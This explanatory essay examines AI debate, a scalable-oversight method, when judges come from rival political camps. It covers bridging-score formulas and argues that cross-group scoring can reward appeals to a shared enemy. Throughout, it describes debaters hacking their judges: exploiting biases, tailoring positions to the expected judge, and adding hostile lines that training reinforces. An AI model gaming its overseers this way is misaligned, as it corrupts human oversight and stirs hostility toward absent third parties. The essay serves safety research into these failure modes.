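# Common-enemy and shared-bias appeals in AI debates scored across rival political camps

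## AI debate before judges from rival political camps

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems that may know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get honest answers to questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even check, alone.

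On a political question, a debater may win by appealing to judges' political loyalties. One possible remedy is to seat judges from rival political camps and give a debater a high score only if it persuades judges in every camp. A *camp* is a group of judges who share a political identity and usually disagree with the rival group. Under this rule, flattering one camp while attacking the other would no longer earn a high score. But rival camps also share a country, foreign enemies and often a low opinion of the powerful, and a debater might win by appealing to these instead. Nobody appears to have trained debaters on such a score yet, so the evidence on whether this would happen is mostly indirect. It comes from social psychology, rating systems already designed to find agreement across groups, and research on AI persuasion.

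### How a debate becomes a training signal

In its simplest form, AI debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with the choice of a holiday destination. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The agent for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not considered any of this, but can now see that the choice depends on whether the passport can arrive in time.

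The judge's verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning. The agents play against copies of themselves, as Go programs do, and gradually learn whatever wins. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the training debates. Any habit of the human judges, good or bad, would therefore pass into the predictor and then into the debaters.

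In the 2018 proposal, each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments instead assign the agents opposite sides to test whether the truthful side wins.

AI debate relies on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a small early test, they trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two agents who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, which sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and that constraint accounted for much of the honest agent's success. Political arguments offer judges little evidence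 that is similarly impossible to fake.

They also offered an argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In this argument, H is a judge who can quickly answer yes or no to easy questions. With a single agent, training can reach questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that for question q, some statement x gets a yes from the judge. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement x gets a yes whatever the opponent's reply y. With enough turns, a quick judge can in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, however long it takes.

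The result is elegant, but its formula covers any statement that gets a yes from the judge, H, whether the debater won that yes with evidence or with flattery. The theorem is useful because its judge is, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "limited but free of error". Human judges are also limited, but they make errors, and some of these are predictable enough for a debater to learn.

### What the method asks of its judges

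The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes debate and related methods as attempts to reduce hard problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable. The judge therefore does not need to be brilliant, but must judge the remaining questions soundly. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the ideal judge has neutral priors and does not know which side the untrusted model favours.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list in-group bias among the human flaws that could spoil the training data for debate. They think debate could amplify either good judgment or bias. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out may reach better verdicts than they could have alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will get debaters who confirm it more skilfully each round. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps above some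 threshold of judging ability and harms below it, but they do not know which side people fall on. They also worry that a system might learn to express policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

On factual questions, researchers can at least find out how bad the problem is, because they have an answer key. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The topic was politically charged, but the claims were still true or false. Debate led to more accurate judgments than hearing from a single AI adviser, and people with mainstream beliefs benefited most. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and found that debate raised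 human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Debates with a known correct answer can also show where the method fails. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness of judges, such as a preference for technical jargon or longer speeches, while leaving the evidence in the story unchanged. The rewriting favoured the side accusing the real culprit in half of these debates and the side accusing an innocent suspect in the other half. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The sample was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites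 that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure does not estimate the effect of rhetoric in general. This selection may be a fair model of training, though, since training also favours arguments that persuade the judge.

That experiment was possible because the researchers knew the culprit and could tell when a verdict was wrong. They also needed an undoctored version of each story for comparison, to isolate the effect of the presentation.

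Facts bear on questions of policy or value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, but these questions have no recorded correct answer. Irving and Askell noted that this is a particular problem for debate, because the method is meant for questions with no other source of truth; if one existed, developers would train on it directly. Without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. Irving and colleagues had already conceded that someone might trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions, and they left experiments on value judgments with biased judges to future work. For years most researchers kept to questions with known answers. When Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, they could not compute judge accuracy, but they found that models tended to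 choose the position that suited the judge they expected to face.

Debate can tolerate some error in human judgments. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum from UK AISI, discusses a version of the game in which a debater can win only with an argument that survives errors in some fraction ε of the human judgments behind it. A commenter asked how anyone would set ε, given that many of the questions have no true answers to check the judges against. In political debates, the errors may also be correlated, because a loyalty or a grudge can bias every judgment in the same direction, and a debater under training pressure will look for such biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation concentrates the surviving mistakes in AI-written research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

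Carro and colleagues (2026) call it *judge hacking* when a debater exploits a judge's biases and prior beliefs. Appeals to political identity are one kind of judge hacking.

### Identity appeals and relevant reasons

In social psychology, an *in-group* is a group that a person identifies with, and an *out-group* is one that they don't. In experiments that began in the 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that people start to favour their own group within minutes, even when the groups are based on something as trivial as a preference for one painter over another. This favouritism also affects perception. In a 2013 experiment by Pascal Molenberghs and colleagues, people in arbitrary teams watched videos of hand movements and judged their own team's to be faster, although the speeds were identical.

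People also belong to many groups at once, and which one they have in mind depends on the situation. Two neighbours who vote for opposing parties see each other as out-group members during an election, but as in-group members when a foreign team comes to play.

An *identity appeal* is an argument that persuades judges by invoking who they are or whom they dislike, rather than by giving reasons that bear on the question. Suppose the question is whether a town should install speed cameras near its schools. If the debater arguing against the cameras knows that the judge is conservative, it can present them as another scheme by progressives who want to control everyone's life. If the judge is progressive, it can argue for the same conclusion by presenting the cameras as a law-and-order project. Neither version addresses whether cameras reduce injuries, what they cost or who would see the footage.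 Facts about those matters would be *relevant reasons*, which make one answer better or worse supported whatever the judge's own camp.

An identity appeal need not contain a lie, since progressives may really have proposed the cameras. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, so requiring debaters to state only facts would not prevent most such appeals. Relying on the opponent to expose the trick is not always enough either, because, as Liu and colleagues observe, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

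Not every argument that appeals to one camp is an identity appeal. A conservative judge may care more about privacy from the state and a progressive judge more about the safety of children who walk to school, or the reverse. An argument from either value is relevant to the question, even if it doesn't persuade half the panel.

Experimenters can tell the two apart without an answer key by changing an influence that should be irrelevant and holding everything else fixed. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones names that sounded either white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicant an employer ought to have hired, but most people agree that the name should not have decided it. Liu and colleagues could make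 the same kind of comparison because they had undoctored versions of their debates. A training run has only one transcript and one verdict, so it rewards the winner without this check.

The remedy changes the scoring instead. Both judges see the same transcript, and the debater must persuade both. The line about meddling progressives now loses the progressive judge, and the line about the law-and-order crowd loses the conservative one. Each is a *partisan appeal*, an identity appeal that attracts one camp and repels the other. A *pooled score*, which averages over all judges regardless of camp, can still reward a partisan appeal if the camp it pleases is large enough. A *cross-group score* is high only if judges in every camp on the panel are persuaded or approve, so winning one camp by insulting the other earns little.

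The closest published work to this idea, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), concerns single AI answers rather than debates. It defines the neutral answer as the one that two opposing groups approve of most equally, chosen from the answers on which neither group's approval could rise without the other's falling.

Agreement between camps is an imperfect filter for irrelevant persuasion because it uses an argument's appeal to both sides as a proxy for its relevance to the question. It can penalize a relevant reason that only one camp cares about, such as the argument from privacy. It can also let through an irrelevant appeal that both camps happen to like.

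### The farmland question

Suppose one AI debater argues that foreign-owned companies should be barred from buying farmland, and another argues against the ban. The judges come from a left camp and a right camp, which disagree about most things, probably including how far a government should interfere in private land sales. But the buyers everyone has in mind come from one foreign state that both camps distrust. No judge comes from that state or works for any of the companies.

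Debaters can argue honestly for or against a ban on foreign companies buying farmland. Purchases by large foreign companies might push land prices beyond the reach of local farmers. A field beside a military base could be useful for surveillance, and a hostile government might order a company to divert its harvest during a shortage. Opponents can argue that officials might be able to review sales and block the dangerous ones without a general ban. Under a ban, farmers who want to sell would lose bidders, and other countries might retaliate against this country's investors. A judge can ask for evidence on any of these points.

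The debater who favours the ban might close by saying, "These people have never wished our country well, and nobody who loves it would sell them the ground under its children's feet." This is irrelevant to prices, bases or harvests. It is as much an identity appeal as the line about meddling progressives, but it insults neither camp, so it would not obviously lower a cross-group score.

This case is harder than the résumés in one respect, because the name of a foreign state is relevant evidence, while most people agree that an applicant's name is no evidence of ability. A rival government may have motives and powers that an ally lacks, so if an experimenter swapped the distrusted state for a friendly one and support for the ban fell, part of the fall could be reasonable. Distrust of the foreign state can enter the debate as plain hostility or as a relevant reason, supported by a claim about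 what that state could do with the land, and the same sentence may express both.

In the debate over speed cameras, insulting one camp helps the opponent because that camp's judges then refuse to be persuaded. In the farmland debate, the people being attacked have no representatives among the judges. A debater that has to win both camps may therefore still be able to exploit the camps' shared hostility toward outsiders.

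## What a cross-group score rewards

Whether exploiting that shared hostility raises a debater's score depends on how the score combines the camps' verdicts. Several online platforms face a similar problem with *bridging-based ranking*, which ranks comments or notes by how well they appeal across a divide. Usually, an item ranks highly when people who normally disagree with each other approve of it. Nobody designed these platforms to judge debates, but their formulas would turn a panel's votes into a cross-group score if "agrees with the statement" were replaced with "is persuaded by the debater".

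### Lowest approval and multiplied approval

On Remesh, a moderator puts an open question to many people at once, and they write answers and vote on one another's. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe using it between April and July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Their simplest score for a statement was its lowest approval rate in any group:

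a_min(s) = min { a(s, G₁), a(s, G₂), … }

Here, s is the statement, G₁ and G₂ are groups of participants, a(s, G₁) is the share of the first group that agrees with s, and "min" takes the smallest share. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second agree, the score is 0.4, and it can rise only if more of the second group agrees. At least 84% of participants on each side supported every statement the process produced. The participants already worked for peace, so we can't infer from this figure how the two publics would have voted.

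Polis, a platform that informed ride-sharing policy in Taiwan, multiplies the approval rates instead. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, set out its formula beside the one from Remesh. In the same notation:

score(s) = a(s, G₁) × a(s, G₂) × …

The statement with 90% and 40% approval scores 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group likes has the same average approval but scores about 0.42.

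The Polis score multiplies the groups' approval rates, so a gain in one group can make up for a loss in another. If a statement's approval goes from 45% in one group and 80% in the other to 90% and 40%, its Polis score stays the same, while its Remesh score falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Blair and colleagues give a case where the two formulas rank statements differently. Suppose 70 people belong to one group and 30 to the other, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement. The Remesh score is highest when 60% of each group approves. The Polis score is higher when all 30 members of the small group and only 30 of the 70 in the large one approve, since 3/7 × 1 is about 0.43 and 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. A debater scored by the product could therefore lose some judges in one camp without lowering its score if it gained enough in the other.

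The platforms also form their groups differently. On Remesh, the organisers usually name the groups in advance. Polis groups people by how they vote. It places them on a map where people with similar votes sit close together, then divides the map into clusters. Both platforms' scores reflect disagreement only between the groups they use. Adding a group to the Remesh formula can lower a statement's score but never raise it, so if nobody lists a group, its objections don't lower the score.

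Konya and colleagues worried that if they listed every group by age, gender, religiosity and so on, a single subgroup's low predicted agreement could rule out a statement that bridged the divide they cared about. They therefore also admitted statements that did well under the method behind Community Notes.

### The Community Notes intercept

Community Notes is the system on X, formerly Twitter, through which users write short notes to correct posts or add context to them. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original model under the feature's earlier name. It predicts every rating as a sum:

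r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The term r_un is the rating that the model predicts user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is this user's leniency. The user's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. Their product is positive when user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model infers viewpoints from which users rate the same notes alike, without any labels for who is left or right. The *note intercept*, i_n, represents how helpful people find the note after the model has adjusted for leniency and viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear in public.

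To fit the model, a computer searches for the values that minimise

Σ (actual rating − r_un)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

The sum runs over all ratings, and the λ terms penalise large values. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i, the penalty on intercepts, at 0.15 and λ_f, the penalty on viewpoint factors, at 0.03. Because intercepts are penalised five times as heavily, the model fits approval with the viewpoint factors where it can, and the note's intercept captures only what is left.

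In a simplified case, one camp has f_u = +1, the other has f_u = −1, μ and i_u are zero, and there are no penalties. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, then i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n and f_n are both 0.5. If both camps rate a note 0.9, then i_n is 0.9 and f_n is 0. The note that only one camp liked gets the lower intercept, even though that camp gave it the highest possible rating.

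With camps of equal size, 0.5 is also the plain average of the ratings. The model gives a different result from the average when the camps are unequal. Suppose 90 raters come from the camp that loved the first note and 10 from the camp that rejected it. The first note's average rises to 0.9, the same as for the note that everyone liked, but its i_n is still 0.5.

So i_n corrects for one camp outnumbering the other, but it is milder than the Remesh minimum, which would give the divided note zero. In this simplified case, the note's i_n of 0.5 would even clear the threshold of 0.40, although in a real fit μ and i_u would usually account for part of that 0.5. X has since added a check on slant. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the current system also requires f_n to lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the divided note, with an f_n of exactly 0.5, just fails.

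All three formulas penalise division in some way, and all use the same inputs, people's votes and the voters' groups or viewpoints. Two ratings of 0.9 produce an i_n of 0.9 whether the note links to a court record or insults a country that both camps dislike. The formulas can distinguish a reason from a prejudice only if people vote differently on the two.

Wojcik and colleagues knew about this weakness. They wrote that poorly sourced notes may appeal to people "by invoking taken-for-granted ideas or assumptions", and that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

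### Does cross-camp approval track good information?

The designers of Community Notes surveyed Twitter users to test whether notes made people less likely to agree with potentially misleading posts. Some respondents saw a post alone, and others saw it with a note. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes picked by the Community Notes model made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the post. Notes picked by a simpler rule, which required 84% of raters to call them helpful, made respondents 22% less likely to agree. The team used this survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, that algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

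This is decent evidence that notes approved by both sides can persuade people on both sides, but weaker evidence that the notes are correct. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the potentially misleading post, and a moving but mistaken note could also have done that. Notes also correct specific factual claims, often with a link that raters can open, while a closing speech about whether foreigners should own farmland gives judges much less to check.

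There is also a political argument for bridging. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), which defends using notes to answer misinformation, observes that people who value free speech as a search for truth fear that regulators will serve private or government interests, and that bridging reduces this risk by leaving the decision to the users collectively. This is a real advantage, because it protects against the bias of a company or ministry that would otherwise decide which corrections appear, but it offers less protection against a bias that the users share.

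The way the 2022 system filtered raters might have strengthened such a bias. After a first run, the algorithm dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, as well as people whose own notes had done badly. Together, these filters removed about half of all raters. They were meant to keep careless or hostile users from influencing the scores, but someone who kept rejecting popular notes because they played on a common prejudice could also fail the 66% test. Andreou and Sirivianos list a filter on rater helpfulness among the parts of the current system too, and they cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters toward the majority view.

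Their own study examines which disagreements the model can represent. They refitted the basic Community Notes model on 212.9 million ratings and placed each rater and note on two viewpoint axes instead of one. The first axis tracked left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

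Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. But the one-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis liked them. A debate panel sorted into left and right would lose the same kind of information. An argument that distrustful members of both camps like and trusting members dislike could get 50% approval in each camp, and so could an argument that leaves everyone lukewarm. Blair and colleagues respond to this kind of problem by averaging the score over many ways of dividing the voters.

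### The farmland debate in numbers

Suppose the debater who favours the farmland ban has one closing speech left, and each camp is evenly split. It could use a partisan appeal, such as blaming the right's landowning friends for selling the country off field by field. It could use a *common-enemy appeal*, an argument that wins agreement by setting all camps against a third party, such as the line about people who have never wished the country well. Or it could give sound reasons, such as the risk of surveillance from a field beside a military base.

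The shifts in the table are invented and are given in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a judge in the camp sides with the debater. An even split is zero, positive numbers favour the debater and negative numbers favour its opponent. The percentages are each camp's final value of p.

| Closing speech | Left camp | Right camp | Pooled score (average shift) | Lowest-camp score |
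|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan appeal | +2.0 (88%) | −0.4 (40%) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Common-enemy appeal | +0.6 (65%) | +0.6 (65%) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sound reasons | +0.5 (62%) | +0.5 (62%) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partisan appeal ranks first under the pooled score. The common-enemy appeal ranks first under the lowest-camp score, which works like the one on Remesh. The lowest-camp score keeps an insult to half the panel from winning, but the sound reasons still lose. Multiplying the percentages, as Polis would, gives the same order as the lowest-camp score, with 0.42 for the common-enemy appeal, 0.39 for the reasons and 0.35 for the partisan appeal.

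Now suppose that the common-enemy appeal is worth only +0.3 in each camp. The sound reasons then win under the lowest-camp score, with 0.5. The formula is the same, and the result differs only because the judges' hostility now moves them less than the arguments about bases and prices do.

If the pooled score averaged percentages instead of log-odds, the original common-enemy appeal would score slightly higher than the partisan one, 64.6% to 64.1%, because a camp already at 88% has little room left to rise. In the stripped-down version of Community Notes, i_n equals these same averages. With these numbers, i_n alone would barely separate the two identity appeals and would rank both above the sound reasons, at 62.2%. The lowest-camp score gives the same order on either scale.

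The general condition is short. Let b_c be the shift that an appeal to a bias produces in camp c, and r_c the shift that the best relevant reasons produce there, both after the opponent has replied. A lowest-camp score rewards the appeal over the reasons when

min b_c > min r_c

that is, when the appeal does better in its weakest camp than the reasons do in theirs. An appeal to a bias that only one camp has will fail this test, because its weakest shift is zero or worse.

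The same condition can work against good arguments, such as the one from privacy in the debate over speed cameras. Suppose that argument moves the right by +1.5 and the left by +0.1. Its pooled score is 0.8, well above the 0.3 of a weak appeal to a common enemy, but its lowest-camp score is only 0.1, so the weak appeal wins under that measure. When the good reasons on a question divide the camps, switching to a cross-group score could therefore reward appeals to a shared prejudice that were not rewarded before.

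A debater can also combine the sound reasons with the weak common-enemy appeal. If their effects add up, the speech scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the reasons alone. Speeches have a length limit, so the hostile sentence takes the place of something else. It is worth including if it adds more in the least persuaded camp than another sentence of evidence would, or if there is no more good evidence to give. So even an appeal too weak to win a debate by itself could appear at the end of every speech.

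### What both camps can have in common

A real panel supplies only votes, without the labels that the table gives each speech. When both camps approve of an argument against the farmland purchases, the cause may be a *shared bias*, which is a disposition in all the camps that moves judgment in a direction the relevant reasons do not support. For example, judges in both camps might dislike everyone from the foreign state, and therefore want to stop a purchase by a company whose founders are dissidents who fled its government.

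Approval from both camps can also come from a *shared value*, which is not a bias just because many people hold it. Left and right may both want the country to be able to feed itself in a shortage. An argument that the sales would endanger this is relevant to the question, and its appeal to both camps counts in its favour.

A cross-group score can also reward *shared knowledge*. Judges on both sides may know that one of the fields overlooks a runway. If the debater persuades both camps by pointing this out, the score is working as its designers intended, because a fact is more useful to a panel when neither side disputes it.

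*Warranted distrust* is the one that most resembles a bias. If the foreign state once promised not to use a port for military purposes and then broke that promise, judges in both camps have good grounds to doubt a similar promise about farmland. Like the biased judges, they are suspicious of an outsider, but their suspicion is based on what the outsider did and extends only to questions on which that conduct is evidence.

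A cross-group score treats the four alike. Penalising everything the camps agree on would be the wrong fix, because it would throw out shared values and knowledge along with the prejudice. Some cases are hard to classify even with unlimited time.

If a tobacco company pays for a study of its new nicotine pouch and announces that the study found no harm, both camps discount the result. They have reason to, since tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer and paid for research that helped them do it. "Remember who paid for this" is an argument against a disliked third party, but it is also relevant.

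It is difficult to decide how large the discount should be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge initially thinks the pouch is equally likely to be safe or harmful. An independent laboratory would report no harm 80% of the time if the pouch were safe and 20% of the time if it were harmful. Such a report is four times as likely if the pouch is safe as if it is harmful, so it should raise the judge's confidence that the pouch is safe from 50% to 80%. The company shelves studies it doesn't like, so it can produce a favourable one 90% of the time if the pouch is safe and 60% of the time if it is harmful. Its study is only one and a half times as likely if the pouch is safe, so it should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to only 60%.

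The drop from 80% to 60% is warranted distrust. The debater who argues that the pouch is harmful then adds that these are the people who lied to the judges' grandparents, and both camps fall to 40%. This second drop is shared bias, because the judges are now treating a weakly favourable study as evidence of harm, which nothing in the example supports. The debater's score rises throughout the fall from 80% to 40%, and the formula does not mark 60% as the point where the judges should have stopped.

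On a real question, nobody could say with confidence that the stopping point was 60%. It depends on how many studies the company shelved, which outsiders rarely know, so two careful judges might settle on 55% and 70%. If independent laboratories later repeated the study and got the same result, the original funding would matter much less, and it would be hard to defend a panel that still dismissed the finding because of the company's name.

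### Prejudices that bridge

Ovadya and Thorburn, who did the most to develop the idea of bridging, discuss this problem in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They define the goal of bridging as greater understanding and trust across divides, and treat approval from people who normally disagree as a promising sign of it. They write that people think such approval goes together with accuracy and good faith, but caution that the evidence for this is limited. They also concede that bridging may be "too neutral a goal". Some people on the left and some on the right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that prejudice connects the two sides as well as a good idea would. Ovadya and Thorburn call this an undesirable form of bridging and conclude that designers may need to constrain which bridges a system encourages.

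If none of the minority in their example are on the panel, that minority is an *absent party*, a group that the verdict affects but that has no judges. Its members could also be on the panel and still have little influence. If they make up 5% of each camp and all of them reject an argument that every other judge accepts, approval in both camps is 95%, which is an excellent score on any of the three formulas.

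Ovadya and Thorburn also ask, as open questions, how people might game a bridging system and what "bridging-bait" would look like. The term plays on engagement-bait, the sensational material that people post because platforms reward clicks. Ovadya and Thorburn don't connect this question to their example of the prejudice, but it looks like a plausible answer, because someone who wanted a high score by any means could look for a group that both sides already disliked.

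A cross-group score could also reward other things. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) considers platforms that promote posts for their curiosity or compassion, and suggests that users might respond with sarcastic questions, or post a cruel remark and have someone reply to it with sympathy. These tricks exploit a measure of tone, and a panel that votes on who won would be less vulnerable to them. Bland content that offends nobody can also score well. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vague wording, which each camp can read as it likes, has the same advantage. It scored statements in four sets from Polis by the lower of two groups' agreement rates, and found no stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to do better. But the statements came from a consultation, and an AI system trained to raise the score might find kinds of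 vagueness that people there did not use.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this kind of training for Community Notes. Language models would write notes, people would continue to rate them, and the ratings would be used to improve the models. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback and expect it to help models write notes that are accurate, unbiased and helpful to a broad audience. This is an easier setting than a debate about farmland, because the notes would still be short corrections and human raters would still be the final judges. But a model can try many more wordings than a human contributor, and if hostility toward some third party raised the ratings in both camps, training would reinforce the wordings that expressed it.

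## Appeals to a common enemy

The numbers in the farmland table are invented, including the +0.6 shift that the common-enemy appeal produced in each camp. Real judges might shift by more or less than that, or the two camps might shift in opposite directions. Social scientists have written about common enemies for more than a century and have run some experiments, but apparently none with an AI debater and judges from rival parties.

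De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, reviews this work across several disciplines and defines the *common-enemy effect* as an increase in cooperation among people who face the same enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. The effect would have to take another form on a debate panel, because the judges don't need to cooperate and each only has to side with the debater. The enemy also has to be a person or a group, because a natural threat such as a flood has no motives for a debater to attack and no members whom the verdict could harm.

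### Enemies, floods and shared goals

A flood and an invading army can both threaten everyone in a valley, but they give residents different reasons to help each other. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, a game theory paper, models the difference. In an example with invented numbers, two neighbours each decide whether to work on the valley's defences, and whoever works gives up 3 points.

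When two neighbours fight a flood, their efforts add up. Each one's work is worth 2 to both of them but takes 3 from the one who does it. If both work, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one works, that neighbour ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Each does better by staying at home whatever the other does, so neither works, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

An intelligent attacker looks for the gap in the wall, so the defence is only as good as the smaller of the two neighbours' efforts. Suppose the defence is worth 4 to each neighbour if both work and nothing if either stays at home. A neighbour who expects the other to work then gets a net 1 by working and 0 by staying at home. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where cooperation can sustain itself as long as each side trusts the other to work.

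A well-informed and benevolent government may therefore prefer not to tell the public that a threat is natural. A debater arguing for flood defences would have a similar reason to find somebody to blame for the flood. However, in the model in *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders move first and visibly, which exposes anyone who does not defend, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random.

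Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, cite an experiment by Barclay and Benard in which people cooperated more when the researchers described a threat as social rather than asocial. They also cite studies in which natural disasters increased trust, shared identity and willingness to help, at least at first, so people can evidently unite without an enemy.

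Rival groups can also unite without a shared threat. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif used the term *superordinate goal* for something that two groups both badly want and neither can get alone. In the farmland debate, a secure food supply could be such a goal, and a debater could appeal to it without encouraging the judges to hate anyone. The common-enemy appeal is the part of the argument that would still persuade the judges if the farmland sales posed no danger to the food supply.

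### From Simmel to Burke

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the classic account of how enemies unite people in *The Sociology of Conflict*, published in English in 1904. He thought that France owed its sense of nationhood mainly to its wars against the English. His weakest example of such unity was a few strangers in a railway carriage who notice that they all dislike the vulgar manners of some other passengers. They do not speak or act together, but they feel that they are on the same side until the journey ends. Judges on a panel who have never met are more like these strangers than like the medieval French.

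Simmel also knew that a common enemy could divide a group. In peacetime, he observed, people who dislike each other can live side by side without settling their differences, but a fight with outsiders pushes them so close together that they must either tolerate each other completely or separate. He concluded that a foreign war may unite a divided state or destroy it.

His best example for a cross-group score comes from the British Parliament. Robert Walpole led a Whig government, and the most radical Whigs joined their worst enemies, the high Tories, to bring him down. Each group disliked Walpole because he seemed too close to the other. So rivals can agree on an enemy for incompatible reasons. In the farmland debate, the left camp might dislike the buyers because they are large corporations, and the right camp because they answer to a foreign state. A debater would then do best with a sentence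 vague enough to appeal to both camps.

Unity of this kind may not last. Simmel thought that groups often fall apart once they run out of enemies, and that making sure they always have some could be shrewd politics. Gresham College's *Do governments and societies need enemies?* quotes Abraham Lincoln's earlier, related observation that Americans had once directed their hatred at the British instead of at each other. He expected their passions to divide them now that the British threat had gone. This weakness matters less to a debater than to a statesman, because a debater needs the unity only until the judges vote.

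Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, reworked Simmel's essay into general propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He added a condition that later researchers kept returning to, which is that an outside conflict strengthens a group only if its members already think the group is worth preserving and believe the threat affects them all. If they think the danger affects only another part of the group, the conflict may divide them further.

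The American literary critic Kenneth Burke analyzed Hitler's rhetoric in "The Rhetoric of Hitler's 'Battle'," an essay published in the summer of 1939, soon after two complete English translations of *Mein Kampf* appeared. Pauley recounts in *Criticism in Context* that many reviewers had merely called Hitler vulgar or insane. Burke thought such reviews gratified decent readers without teaching them anything. He wanted to know what sort of "medicine" Hitler had concocted so that Americans could guard against a similar one at home.

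*Kenneth Burke's Counter Spectacle and the Problem of Unity in Political Culture* says Burke criticised Hitler's attempt to unite Germany by dividing it from his opponents, above all from non-German ethnic groups. Burke saw that people with nothing else in common can still share an enemy. He also saw that the enemy served as an explanation. By blaming Jews for Germany's real economic troubles, Hitler avoided having to explain them in economic terms.

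A debater could make the same substitution in the farmland debate. If land prices have doubled, the cause might be cheap credit, a shortage of land for sale or purchases by foreign companies. A debater who gets both camps angry at the foreign companies may never have to show how much of the rise those companies caused. But Burke was analysing a book and had no measurements of its readers, so we can't tell from his essay how much of Hitler's support came from this device and how much from unemployment or intimidation.

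### The boys' camps

Sherif and his colleagues tested the effect of a common enemy on children. Between 1949 and 1954, they ran three summer camps for boys aged eleven and twelve, who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers formed groups, set them against each other in contests for prizes, and watched hostility develop. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* mentions name-calling, physical fights and the destruction of a rival group's cabin.

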